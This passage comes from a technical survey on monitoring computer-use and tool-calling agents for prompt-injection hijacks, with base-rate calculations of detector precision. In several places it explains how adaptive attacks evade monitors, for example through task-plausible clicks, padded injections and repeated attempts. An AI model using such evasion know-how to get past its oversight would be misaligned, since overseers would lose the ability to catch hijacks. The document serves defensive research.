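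Zhang and colleagues also took the adaptive pages that had reliably worked against DeAction with the original computer-use agent and tried them on agents built on two other models. The pages compromised both agents about 95% of the time with DeAction, compared with 98% to 100% of the time without it. An attacker could therefore develop a page on one agent and use it against another.

DeAction's protection held up better with the browser agent, but it also raised far more false alarms there. On ordinary pages, some with a normal cookie banner, it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs with the browser agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. It also let through about three-quarters of the adaptive attacks on the browser agent, so an alarm with that agent is very weak evidence of an attack.

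These figures are not a direct test of DeAction as Ning and colleagues built it, because Zhang and colleagues replaced its judge with Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The smallest judge in the original tests had 32 billion and a recall of only 63.3% on MisActBench, compared with 76.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. A stronger judge would probably have done better against both kinds of attack, though nobody has shown by how much.

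Zhang and colleagues also replayed runs they had recorded without a defence and stopped each one at the first alarm. In a replay, the agent can't revise an action after DeAction flags it. In real use, some of the false alarms would have delayed the agent by a few seconds rather than ended the task. The agent was also a small model that fell for most of the pop-ups when undefended, whereas the undefended agents in Ning and colleagues' tests fell for 32% to 60% of attacks.

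The pattern of failures fits the mimicry argument. On the fixed pages, DeAction flagged clicks on pop-ups about notifications and browser extensions because they had nothing to do with the user's task. On the adaptive pages for the browser agent, the compromise rate was 43.3% when the agent had to grant a permission. The reported averages imply rates of about 98% when it had to type into a sign-in form and about 81% when it only had to download a file. Granting a permission looks unrelated to finding a hotel, while signing in looks like something a hotel website might require.

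DeAction did much better against pop-ups from VPI-Bench, which contain explicit harmful instructions. It reduced compromise of the browser agent from 35.1% to zero, and of the computer-use agent from 82.7% to 32.7% on pages with a malicious download. Such instructions are easier to tell apart from the user's task than a click on "Continue", which is harmful because of a destination that the judge can't see.

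A detector could get the destination from the browser before allowing the click, but it would need to know which addresses are acceptable for the task, and users rarely specify these in their requests. COBRA, which limits the sites that each branch of a plan may contact, might have stopped many of these attacks, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether retraining could solve the problem. WARD, a detector that looks for malicious content on the page, had almost no effect on the fixed attacks. After training on the attack pages, it stopped all of these attacks, but it also raised alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups with the computer-use agent and 76.7% with the browser agent, up from 1.1% for both. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. Its success was also measured on the fixed attacks, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a new round of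 adaptive attacks on the retrained detector.

Across all the defences, adaptive attacks compromised the computer-use agent in 91.87% of runs and the browser agent in 91.99%. The attacks had only ten attempts per page, so these rates aren't an upper limit.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Other kinds of defence have also proved vulnerable. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences for language models, some meant to stop prompt injections and others to stop users from getting forbidden answers. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

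| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training against known attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| A separate detector for harmful text | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| A hidden test the attacker isn't supposed to know | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

Nasr and colleagues chose a suitable attack for each defence and allowed the attacker plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can fail, but not how little effort or computing power that takes. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all.

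None of the twelve defences checks a computer-use agent's clicks. The closest is MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls both times. An attacker succeeded 76% of the time with no specific knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked. Comparing what an agent does in two situations therefore does not by itself protect against an attacker who can influence the comparison.

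Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors "useful—but limited", because they can stop less sophisticated attacks. A detector that catches the copied injections found on many web pages is worth having even if a determined attacker can get past it. But its recall on those injections shouldn't be used to predict how well it will work against that attacker.

Repeated attempts are part of the reason. Suppose each new version of an injection has an independent 6% chance of success, the rate that DeAction allowed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Ning and colleagues' live tests. An attacker who sends ten versions then has a

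$$1 - 0.94^{10} \approx 46\%$$

chance that at least one works. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than this. On the other hand, some injections may have no chance against a good judge however often the attacker sends them.

Wagner and Soto had a complete description of what pH accepted, so they could show that no version of the original attack, as they had defined it, would avoid detection. Nobody has such a description for a language model that judges clicks. Researchers can find an attack that the model accepts, but however many attempts fail, another might still succeed.

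The best available evidence that such a judge works is therefore that skilled people have tried hard to defeat it and failed. AttriGuard has some evidence of this kind from its test against an automated attacker that knew the defence. DeAction has not yet had a comparable test with its original, stronger judges.

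## False alarms when hijacks are rare

A detector can fail even if no attacker tries to evade it, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones when hijacks are rare.

### From error rates to real alarms

Suppose an agent runs $N$ sessions and attackers hijack a share $\pi$ of them. A detector with recall $r$ raises $\pi r N$ alarms on hijacked sessions. If its false-positive rate is $f$, it also raises $(1-\pi) f N$ alarms on innocent ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore

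$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. It can also be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The left side is the number of real alarms for each false one. On the right, $\pi/(1-\pi)$ depends only on how common hijacks are, and $r/f$ depends only on the detector. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, $r/f$ is 90, so an alarm makes the odds of a hijack 90 times higher. In a test set where half the sessions are hijacked, 98.9% of this detector's alarms are real. If one session in 1,000 is hijacked, the detector raises about eleven false alarms for each real one.

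### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to introduce the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test result. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber everyone with the disease.

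Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its logs grow by 1,000,000 records a day. Attackers attempt two intrusions a day, and each affects ten records, so $\pi$ is 20 in 1,000,000, or $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 times. Its precision is then

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-5}}{2 \times 10^{-5} + 0.99998 \times 10^{-5}} \approx \frac{2}{3}$$

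With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision falls to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

When hijacks are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than recall. Axelsson treated every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a detector would raise about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so its precision would be about 2% even with perfect recall.

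The argument also depends on who receives the alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties. Nobody had run experiments on how such officers respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He also repeated old advice to burglars to get around an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. An attacker could similarly get the people monitoring an agent used to false alarms by sending many harmless messages that set off its detector.

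The expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, only between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms would be real. Three others came close, including the best entry in a test that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, but that test used simulated traffic.

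Axelsson acknowledged that his figures for intrusions were assumptions, that he had treated all intrusions as equally easy to detect, and that his result depended on counting ten records as one event. The choice of unit matters for agents too, because a low false-positive rate per click can add up to a very high rate per session.

### Three calculations for computer-use agents

**DeAction at a realistic prevalence.** Ning and colleagues reported a precision of 89.9% and a recall of 76.8% for DeAction. These results imply that it flagged 768 of the 1,000 misaligned steps and about 86 of the 1,264 aligned ones, a false-positive rate of 6.8%. The figures below keep both error rates fixed and change only the prevalence.

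| Share of steps that are misaligned | Precision | False flags per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (the benchmark) | 89.9% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 89 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 890 |

If one step in 1,000 is misaligned, about one flag in 90 is correct. Some correct flags may mark ordinary mistakes by the agent, so the share of flags that indicate a hijack is even lower. The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 6.8% in ordinary use, because DeAction flagged about 16% of steps in live tests without an attacker.

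**Innocent mismatches in a 20-step session.** After training to make its clicks match its stated plans, the agent that Cai and colleagues built still contradicted itself on 10.26% of judgeable steps. If mismatches are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a 20-step session is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1026)^{20} \approx 88.5\%$$

A detector that raised an alarm at any mismatch would raise a false alarm in nearly nine out of ten sessions without a hijack. Even if it caught every hijack, $r/f$ would be only $1/0.885 = 1.13$, so an alarm would raise the odds of a hijack by only 13%. The 10.26% mismatch rate is near the bottom of the range that Dong and colleagues found for other phone agents.

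Real mismatches probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would leave more sessions without any. If they all fell in half of the sessions and were independent within those, about half of all sessions would contain at least one, which is still far too many.

How a detector reads the agent's plan has a larger effect on false alarms. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compares two ways of extracting an agent's stated decision. When software searched free text for the decision, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to contradict itself 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22.0%. When the models marked their decision with a tag, the rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%, so most of the apparent contradictions came from the software misreading the text.

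At those lower rates, 13% to 30% of 20-step sessions would contain a mismatch. A developer using this kind of detector should therefore have the agent state its next action in a fixed format. But working out which button a click will hit also causes errors, which the fixed format can't remove.

**The false-alarm rate a detector needs.** Suppose one session in 1,000 is hijacked, recall is 90%, and half of all alarms should be real. False alarms must then be as common as real ones:

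$$0.999 f = 0.001 \times 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.09\%$$

If a session has 30 steps and a false alarm on any of them counts, the rate $q$ for each step must satisfy

$$1 - (1-q)^{30} = 0.0009 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.003\%$$

This allows one false alarm in about 33,000 innocent steps. DeAction's rate on the benchmark is more than 2,000 times higher.

Showing that a detector meets this standard takes a lot of data. If it raises no false alarms in $n$ independent innocent sessions, we can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.09% therefore takes over 3,300 innocent sessions without a false alarm. The test of COBRA, which limits what each branch of a plan can do, had 138 ordinary runs, and the test of DeAction against adaptive attacks had 60 for each type of agent.

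### What balanced test sets hide

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors that examine records of what agents did. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that also included innocent cases. None of the evaluations varied this share, six did not test on data from a second source, and only one included adaptive attackers.

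Agent-Sentry wrongly blocked about one in twenty legitimate runs. If one run in 1,000 were hijacked, fewer than 2% of the runs it blocked would be real hijacks.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on two benchmarks of agents that call named tools. AgentDrift has 12,536 artificial sessions in five areas, such as email and banking. They also used recordings of 2,686 sessions from AgentDojo, of which 2,294 were hijacked and 392 were not. The detectors scored each session after it finished, and the researchers calculated most of the results assuming that 2% of sessions are hijacked.

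One detector used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the tools an agent had called and features such as the number of steps. On AgentDrift, it gave a hijacked session a higher score than an innocent one 87.9% of the time. This measure, AUROC, is 50% for random guessing and doesn't depend on how common hijacks are. At its alarm threshold, the detector caught 77.1% of hijacks and flagged 19.2% of innocent sessions. When 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each real one.

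#### AlignmentCheck with two different models

AlignmentCheck, Meta's auditor for agents, ranked sessions well on AgentDojo but still raised many false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues ran Meta's published prompt on two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They gave the auditor the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the text that tools had returned. The auditor flagged a session if it objected to any step. The last column assumes the same error rates, but with one session in 1,000 hijacked.

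| Benchmark and model | Hijacked sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Llama | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Claude | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 2.3% |
| AgentDrift, Llama | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| AgentDrift, Claude | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

The two models had almost the same AUROC on AgentDojo, at 0.930 and 0.934, but precision at 2% was more than three times higher with Claude. On AgentDrift, Claude raised more false alarms than Llama. A developer therefore can't assume that precision measured with one model, or on one kind of task, will hold for another.

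The 32.0% is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20.3% to 59.1%. AgentDojo supplied only 392 innocent sessions, so the 3.8% false-positive rate represents about 15 false alarms. Some of these occurred because Claude refused to answer and the software counted the refusal as an alarm. Excluding refusals lowers the rate to 2.8%. Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo before, so both results there may be somewhat too favorable.

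#### Innocent sessions that look suspicious

Precision also depends on the mix of innocent sessions. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", innocent sessions that are difficult to tell apart from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary innocent sessions and 38.7% of the hard ones. With hijacks fixed at 2% of sessions, its precision was 11.7% if all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them were hard.

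An agent that only saves invoices rarely has a legitimate reason to email an outside address, but an agent that works for an accountant may need to every hour. The same detector could easily be three times as precise on the first agent as on the second, even if attackers hijacked both equally often.

#### Training on one benchmark and testing on another

None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, where their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detector reached between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so at least some of them can learn to detect hijacks in AgentDojo.

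The best detectors had probably learned quirks of how the researchers built the benchmarks. A detector that read the full text of each session was almost perfect when trained and tested on the same benchmark, but scored only 0.520 when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no innocent ones. In AgentDrift, even the token "2026" helped distinguish the sessions, since it appeared in 74.2% of the ordinary innocent training sessions and only 4.6% of the attacked ones.

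Sommer and Paxson made a more general version of this point in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). As Abbasi and colleagues summarise it, detecting intrusions as anomalies doesn't fit the closed-world assumption of most machine learning, which is that the cases a system handles in use belong to the same categories as its training examples. The assumption is reasonable for a program that reads handwritten digits, because its training can include examples of all ten, but nobody can collect examples of every attack or of everything an innocent user might ask an agent to do.

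New software can also increase false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that the logistic regression had learned from, its false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The rate for a small neural network rose from 4.5% to 73.7%, though hiding tool names at random during training largely prevented this increase. A threshold that worked well may therefore fail after a company installs a new program, even if the attacks have not changed.

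#### A cue that the attacker writes

Several of the trained detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, which was shorter in AgentDrift's attacked sessions. An attacker who writes an email controls its length, so Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected text and rescored the sessions. Recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the logistic regression, from 68.2% to zero for the neural network, and from 79.6% to 53.1% for a detector that compared the meaning of each step.

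They did not test whether the longer injections would still hijack an agent. In AgentDojo, hijacked sessions had slightly longer text than innocent ones, the reverse of the pattern in AgentDrift. AgentDrift's pattern came from how its sessions were generated, but a detector that relied on it would still have looked good when tested on that benchmark.

AlignmentCheck avoided this weakness because it didn't receive the returned text. Abbasi and colleagues suggest that judging whether an action serves the user's request may be closer to what defines a hijack, which would explain why AlignmentCheck worked on both benchmarks. Their experiment can't confirm this.

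### How common hijacks might be

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many computer-use sessions attackers hijack. A rough estimate multiplies exposure $e$, the share of sessions in which the agent meets an injection, by $s$, the chance that the injection works:

$$\pi \approx e \times s$$

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and checked the matches. It confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. An agent that opened 20 of the 1.2 billion addresses at random would have a 0.016% chance of encountering an injection.

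Many of those injections would do little harm. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, and others were meant to promote a product or stop AI systems from using a site's content. In a larger collection that included two other sources, about 70% of injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as code comments, so an agent that works only from screenshots wouldn't see them.

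However, the search relied on a list of known phrases and covered few pages that require a login. The researchers describe their count as a lower bound, according to trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026). Such data would not include the stranger's email in the invoice task.

The number may also be growing. A daily.dev summary of Google's research reports that malicious detections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although most of the injections Google found were pranks, experiments or attempts to influence search results. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Google's data came from two to three billion crawled pages a month and excluded social media.

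The chance that an injection succeeds varies much more between tests. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing real injections. The models complied with the injections at most 8% of the time when they received plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when they received the page with its structure preserved. Summarising a page is easier to protect than operating a computer, because the model has fewer ways to act on an injection.

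Vendors' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, include attacks designed to succeed. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models are much harder to hijack. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, and a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

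Combining these figures gives a very wide range. The web page exposure comes from the field data, but the email exposures are assumptions. The last column shows the false-alarm rate per session at which half of all alarms would be real, assuming 90% recall.

| Situation | Exposure | Success | Prevalence | False-alarm rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random web pages | 0.016% | 1.1% | 1.8 per million | 0.00016% |
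| Email, newer model | 1% | 2.0% | 0.02% | 0.018% |
| Email, older model without safeguards | 1% | 17.8% | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Email under heavy attack, older model without safeguards | 10% | 17.8% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

A rate of one hijacked session in 1,000 is therefore probably too high for ordinary browsing with a current model, but it could be too low for a mailbox that attackers specifically target. The 2% rate that Abbasi and colleagues use would require conditions like those in the last row of the table.

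A more resistant model also makes each of the detector's alarms less likely to be real. If $s$ falls from 17.8% to 2.0%, the user is safer because there are about one-ninth as many hijacks, but the number of false alarms hardly changes.

### When false alarms are affordable

Axelsson's requirement that about half of all alarms be real comes from the limits of a human operator. A less precise detector can still be worth having if checking an alarm is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. If a check costs $c$ and catching a hijack prevents a loss $L$, checking alarms pays when

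$$\text{precision} > \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a person takes a minute to check an alarm, at a cost of 50 cents, and a successful hijack would cost $500. Checking alarms then breaks even if 0.1% of them are real. DeAction's precision is well above that, at 1.1%, so finding each real hijack would cost about $45.

The formula assumes that the person examines the ninetieth alarm as carefully as the first. If Axelsson was right about operators, they won't, so human checks are worthwhile only at a much higher precision than the formula gives. The harm from an error also depends on the action, since a false alarm about closing a window does much less harm than failing to flag a hijacked money transfer.

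#### Having a machine check the alarms

Fatigue from false alarms isn't a problem when a machine reviews them. If a second check cost about 1.1 cents, the same as DeAction's original one, checking 90 alarms to find one real case would cost about a dollar.

Adding a second check can also make the alarms more precise. With DeAction's error rates, each check that flags an action multiplies the odds that it is misaligned by about $0.768/0.068 \approx 11.3$. If one step in 1,000 is misaligned and the checks make independent mistakes, requiring two checks to flag an action would bring precision to 11%, and requiring three would bring it to 59%. Recall would fall to 59% and then 45%, because every check would have to flag a misaligned action to raise an alarm.

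The mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both checks use similar models and the same screenshot. For example, when Ning and colleagues added DeAction's longer analysis to its fast check, the number of correct flags for each false one rose from 2.4 to 5.8, an improvement by a factor of only about 2.4, not 11. A check that used different evidence, such as the recipient's address in the user's contacts, would probably add more.

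*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic follow-up on agents that were failing at their tasks, not hijacked ones. Its monitor checks for signs of trouble, such as unusually long output or a mismatch in which the agent writes that it will try something different and then repeats one of its last three actions. The monitor doesn't call another model, so running it at every step takes little compute.

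Kumar and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only successful runs, so they need no examples of failures. The method guarantees with 95% confidence that no more than a chosen share of successful runs will raise an alarm, as long as future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. With a limit of 10%, 6.6% of successful runs raised an alarm, and the monitor caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. Passing alarms to a stronger model, which was needed on only 38 runs, recovered 23 of 70 failures.

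This worked because failures were common. The agent failed on 71 of 361 tasks, so at those error rates about 60% of alarms would be real. If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, the same error rates would mean that only 0.6% of alarms were real. A developer could use the same method to set a threshold for hijacks using only sessions without hijacks, but would need thousands of those sessions to certify the 0.09% false-alarm rate.

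#### Looking where injections are likely

Prevalence is an average over sessions with very different risks. Suppose one session in 1,000 is hijacked, but all the hijacks occur in the tenth of sessions that involve messages from unknown senders. Prevalence in those sessions is 1%. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 8% if it checked every session and 48% if it checked only the risky ones. Checking only the risky sessions would catch just as many hijacks and raise about a tenth as many false alarms.

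The field data suggest that injections are concentrated. The 9,676 pages with injections that Khodayari and colleagues found belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts. Site operators wrote roughly 81% of the injections themselves, so avoiding those sites would remove most of the injections in the sample.

But an attacker can also choose where to put an injection. Nearly a fifth of the injections in the sample were in content that users had posted on a site, such as job advertisements and comments. A detector that skipped well-known sites would miss these, so it is safer to define risk by who could have written the text than by the site's reputation.

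## Combining the signal with other evidence and responding to alarms

A detector too weak to act on alone can still be useful, because its alarm raises the estimated probability of a hijack and other evidence can raise it further. An alarm multiplies the odds of a hijack by the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate. AlignmentCheck running on Claude had a ratio of $0.883/0.038 \approx 23$ on AgentDojo, so its alarm raises a one-in-1,000 chance of a hijack to about 2%.

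Suppose another detector, with a ratio of 40, also raises an alarm, and its errors have nothing to do with AlignmentCheck's. The ratios multiply:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{999} \times 23.2 \times 40 \approx 0.93$$

The probability is about 48%. But requiring both alarms lowers recall. If the other detector catches 80% of hijacks, only about 71% will trigger both alarms.

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. When AlignmentCheck doesn't flag a session, the likelihood ratio is $0.117/0.962 \approx 0.12$, so the odds of a hijack fall to about an eighth of their previous value. A developer who multiplies these ratios together can respond to one strong alarm or several weak ones without requiring every detector to agree.

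### Detectors that make the same mistakes

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the detectors' errors are independent. In general, for alarms $A$ and $B$, with $H$ for a hijacked session and $I$ for an innocent one, the combined ratio is

$$\frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid I)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, H)}{P(B \mid A, I)}$$

The right-hand factor covers only sessions that have already set off $A$. Suppose detector $B$ flags 80% of hijacked sessions and 2% of innocent ones, but 20% of the innocent sessions that AlignmentCheck has already flagged. The likelihood ratio for $B$'s alarm is then 4 (80/20) instead of 40 (80/2), and the probability of a hijack rises to only 8.5%.

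Two models that read the same screenshot are likely to have this problem, since an unusual but honest email can confuse both and a persuasive malicious one can fool both. Using models from different vendors may not help much. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) finds that judges of agent actions from different vendors give the same wrong answer in most cases where both are wrong. It also cites an older result by Eckhardt and Lee that independently written programs tend to fail together simply because some cases are harder than others. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), a shared source (correlation 0.70) was a much better predictor of which monitors would wrongly reject payments together than a shared model family (0.17).

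Signals therefore work better together when they draw on different information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that combines two such signals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, one component scans web pages and files for injections before the agent reads them. Another evaluates the agent's actions using only the user's messages and the tool calls. An injection has to get past the scanner and then produce an action that seems justified to the second component, which doesn't receive the injected text.

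### Adding up evidence over a session

A fixed threshold, applied at step after step, will eventually produce an alarm by chance, as *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) notes. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, avoids this by keeping a running product:

$$\Lambda_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{hijacked})}{P(x_i \mid \text{innocent})}$$

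Here $x_i$ is the detector's output at step $i$. The test raises an alarm when $\Lambda_t$ reaches an upper threshold $U$, treats the session as not hijacked if $\Lambda_t$ falls to a lower threshold, and otherwise waits for another step. The designer can choose $U = (1-b)/a$, where $a$ is the tolerable false-alarm rate and $b$ is the tolerable miss rate (*Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control*, 2026). With $a = 0.1\%$ and $b = 10\%$, $U$ is 900.

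Suppose a detector flags 30% of hijacked steps and 10% of innocent ones. If a single flag raises an alarm, 88% of innocent 20-step sessions will have a false alarm. With the sequential test, at most about 0.11% will, if the steps are independent. But each flag multiplies $\Lambda_t$ by only 3, so starting from 1 it takes seven flags in a row to reach 900. The invoice hijack takes only four actions. Even if the detector flagged all of them, $\Lambda_t$ would reach only 81 by the time the attack finished. A sequential test is therefore better suited to attacks that take many steps.

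An agent can also behave innocently for ten steps and then open a malicious email, so a monitor shouldn't stop watching once a session looks innocent. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, deals with this by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

Here $s_t$ is the suspicion score for one step and $k$ is a typical innocent score. If $k$ is 0.43, four steps that each score 0.48 exceed it by a total of 0.20, although none reaches a single-step threshold of 0.50.

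Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested this on agents that call named tools, with malicious instructions spread over several steps. For attacks that copied a code repository, the planted instructions raised the total more than harmless insertions did in 71% of comparisons. For other file actions, the figure was 17%, because the detector gave attacks and innocent actions about the same score. Corll concludes that accumulation can amplify a weak signal but can't create one. The repository test had only four attacked sessions and six innocent ones, so it provides little evidence of how large the benefit is.

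False alarms that cluster in difficult tasks also break the assumption that steps are independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a test that does not need this assumption. The test monitors a whole deployment and requires only an upper limit on the chance of an unsafe event in each new task, whatever happened in earlier ones. For a hijack detector, that limit would have to hold even for the tasks most likely to cause false alarms, so the test would need more evidence before raising an alarm. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to a model's scores of an agent's work and controls the false-alarm rate. It was built to recognise failing runs, and its use on harmful runs has only been suggested.

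### Detectors that read the page

A detector can also look for the injection itself. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does this by reading the user's request, the screenshot and the page's text. It runs while the agent is deciding what to do. The version with 8 billion parameters takes 3.2 seconds, less than the 5.4 to 7.7 seconds the tested agents needed, so it adds no delay.

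The researchers trained the guard on artificial web pages made with GPT-5. On 1,000 similar pages, half with injections, it caught 98.4% of the injections and raised no false alarms. On pop-up attacks placed on popular real websites, it caught 90.2%. The reported accuracy and precision imply a false-positive rate of about 8% and a likelihood ratio of about 11. Adding a sentence to the attacks that told the guard to report the page as safe mostly didn't help them avoid detection, and on one benchmark it made them easier to detect. The sentence was fixed, though, and an attacker who adjusted it after each failure might do better.

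WebAgentGuard's alarm means that the page contains an injection, not that the agent has obeyed it. If an agent obeys 2% of the injections it meets, only one correct alarm in 50 involves a hijack. The alarm is probably more useful for triggering stricter checks on the agent's next actions than for ending the session.

Two re-evaluations of other page-reading detectors suggest that their error rates often don't carry over to new data. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) replayed correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without any attack and ran fifteen text detectors on the results, so every alarm was false. False-positive rates ranged from zero to over 90%. One detector, PIGuard, flagged the message "Password updated" as an injection with complete confidence, and would have stopped about 60% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo.

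With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. The likelihood ratio of its alarms was therefore about 95 on BIPIA and 2 on AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data had included more than 1,000 BIPIA examples. The best detector on both agent benchmarks was trained on material that resembled tool results, and it caught 82% and 100% of the injections at the same false-alarm rate. False-alarm rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, so a developer can learn a lot about a detector's false-alarm rate by running it on an agent's ordinary traffic.

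In *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), the best detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts but 31% of security-related prompts from public collections. Even if it caught every attack, an alarm on such text would have a likelihood ratio of only about 3. No threshold brought this false-positive rate below 10% while keeping detection good overall. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so 31% isn't an estimate for everyday use, but an agent that reads a security team's mail will see a lot of similar text.

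Neither study tested WebAgentGuard, but it was also trained on artificial examples, and its false-alarm rate rose from zero to about 8% when the pages changed.

### Decoys that no honest task touches

A decoy is something an agent has no reason to use unless it has been hijacked, so any use of it is suspicious. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) gave agents three fake tools, one of them named `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, and five fake credentials. They also listed approved values, such as known bank accounts, and raised an alarm if a tool call used any other value.

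On GPT-4o-mini, AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks that the agent obeyed (90.7%), with no false alarms in 485 innocent runs. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.79%, so an alarm is at least about 115 times as likely in a hijacked run as in an innocent one. That likelihood ratio would raise a one-in-1,000 chance of a hijack to at least 10%. But the 485 runs were 97 tasks repeated five times, and Corll warns against counting repeats of a task as independent evidence. With only 97 independent runs, the false-positive rate could be as high as 3.8% and the likelihood ratio as low as 24.

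The decoys raised few of the alarms on this model. The list of approved values raised 120 alarms and the fake tools 15, while the fake credentials raised none in the standard tests because the agents had no reason to open the files containing them. The paper's counts also conflict, since it reports 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, all caught, but none in an undefended test of the same size.

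The fake tools were hard for an attacker to avoid. Some attacks told agents that a tool was a trap, but the agents still called the fake tools 87 times. However, an attacker can avoid all three measures by using a real tool with approved values, such as emailing a contact already on the list.

AgentShield monitors tool calls, so a developer would have to adapt its fake tools for an agent that clicks. The developer could put a fake password file on the desktop or a fake administrator account in the contact list. An agent exploring an unfamiliar screen might open such a file by accident, so the developer would need to test the false-positive rate again.

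### Where the monitor has to sit

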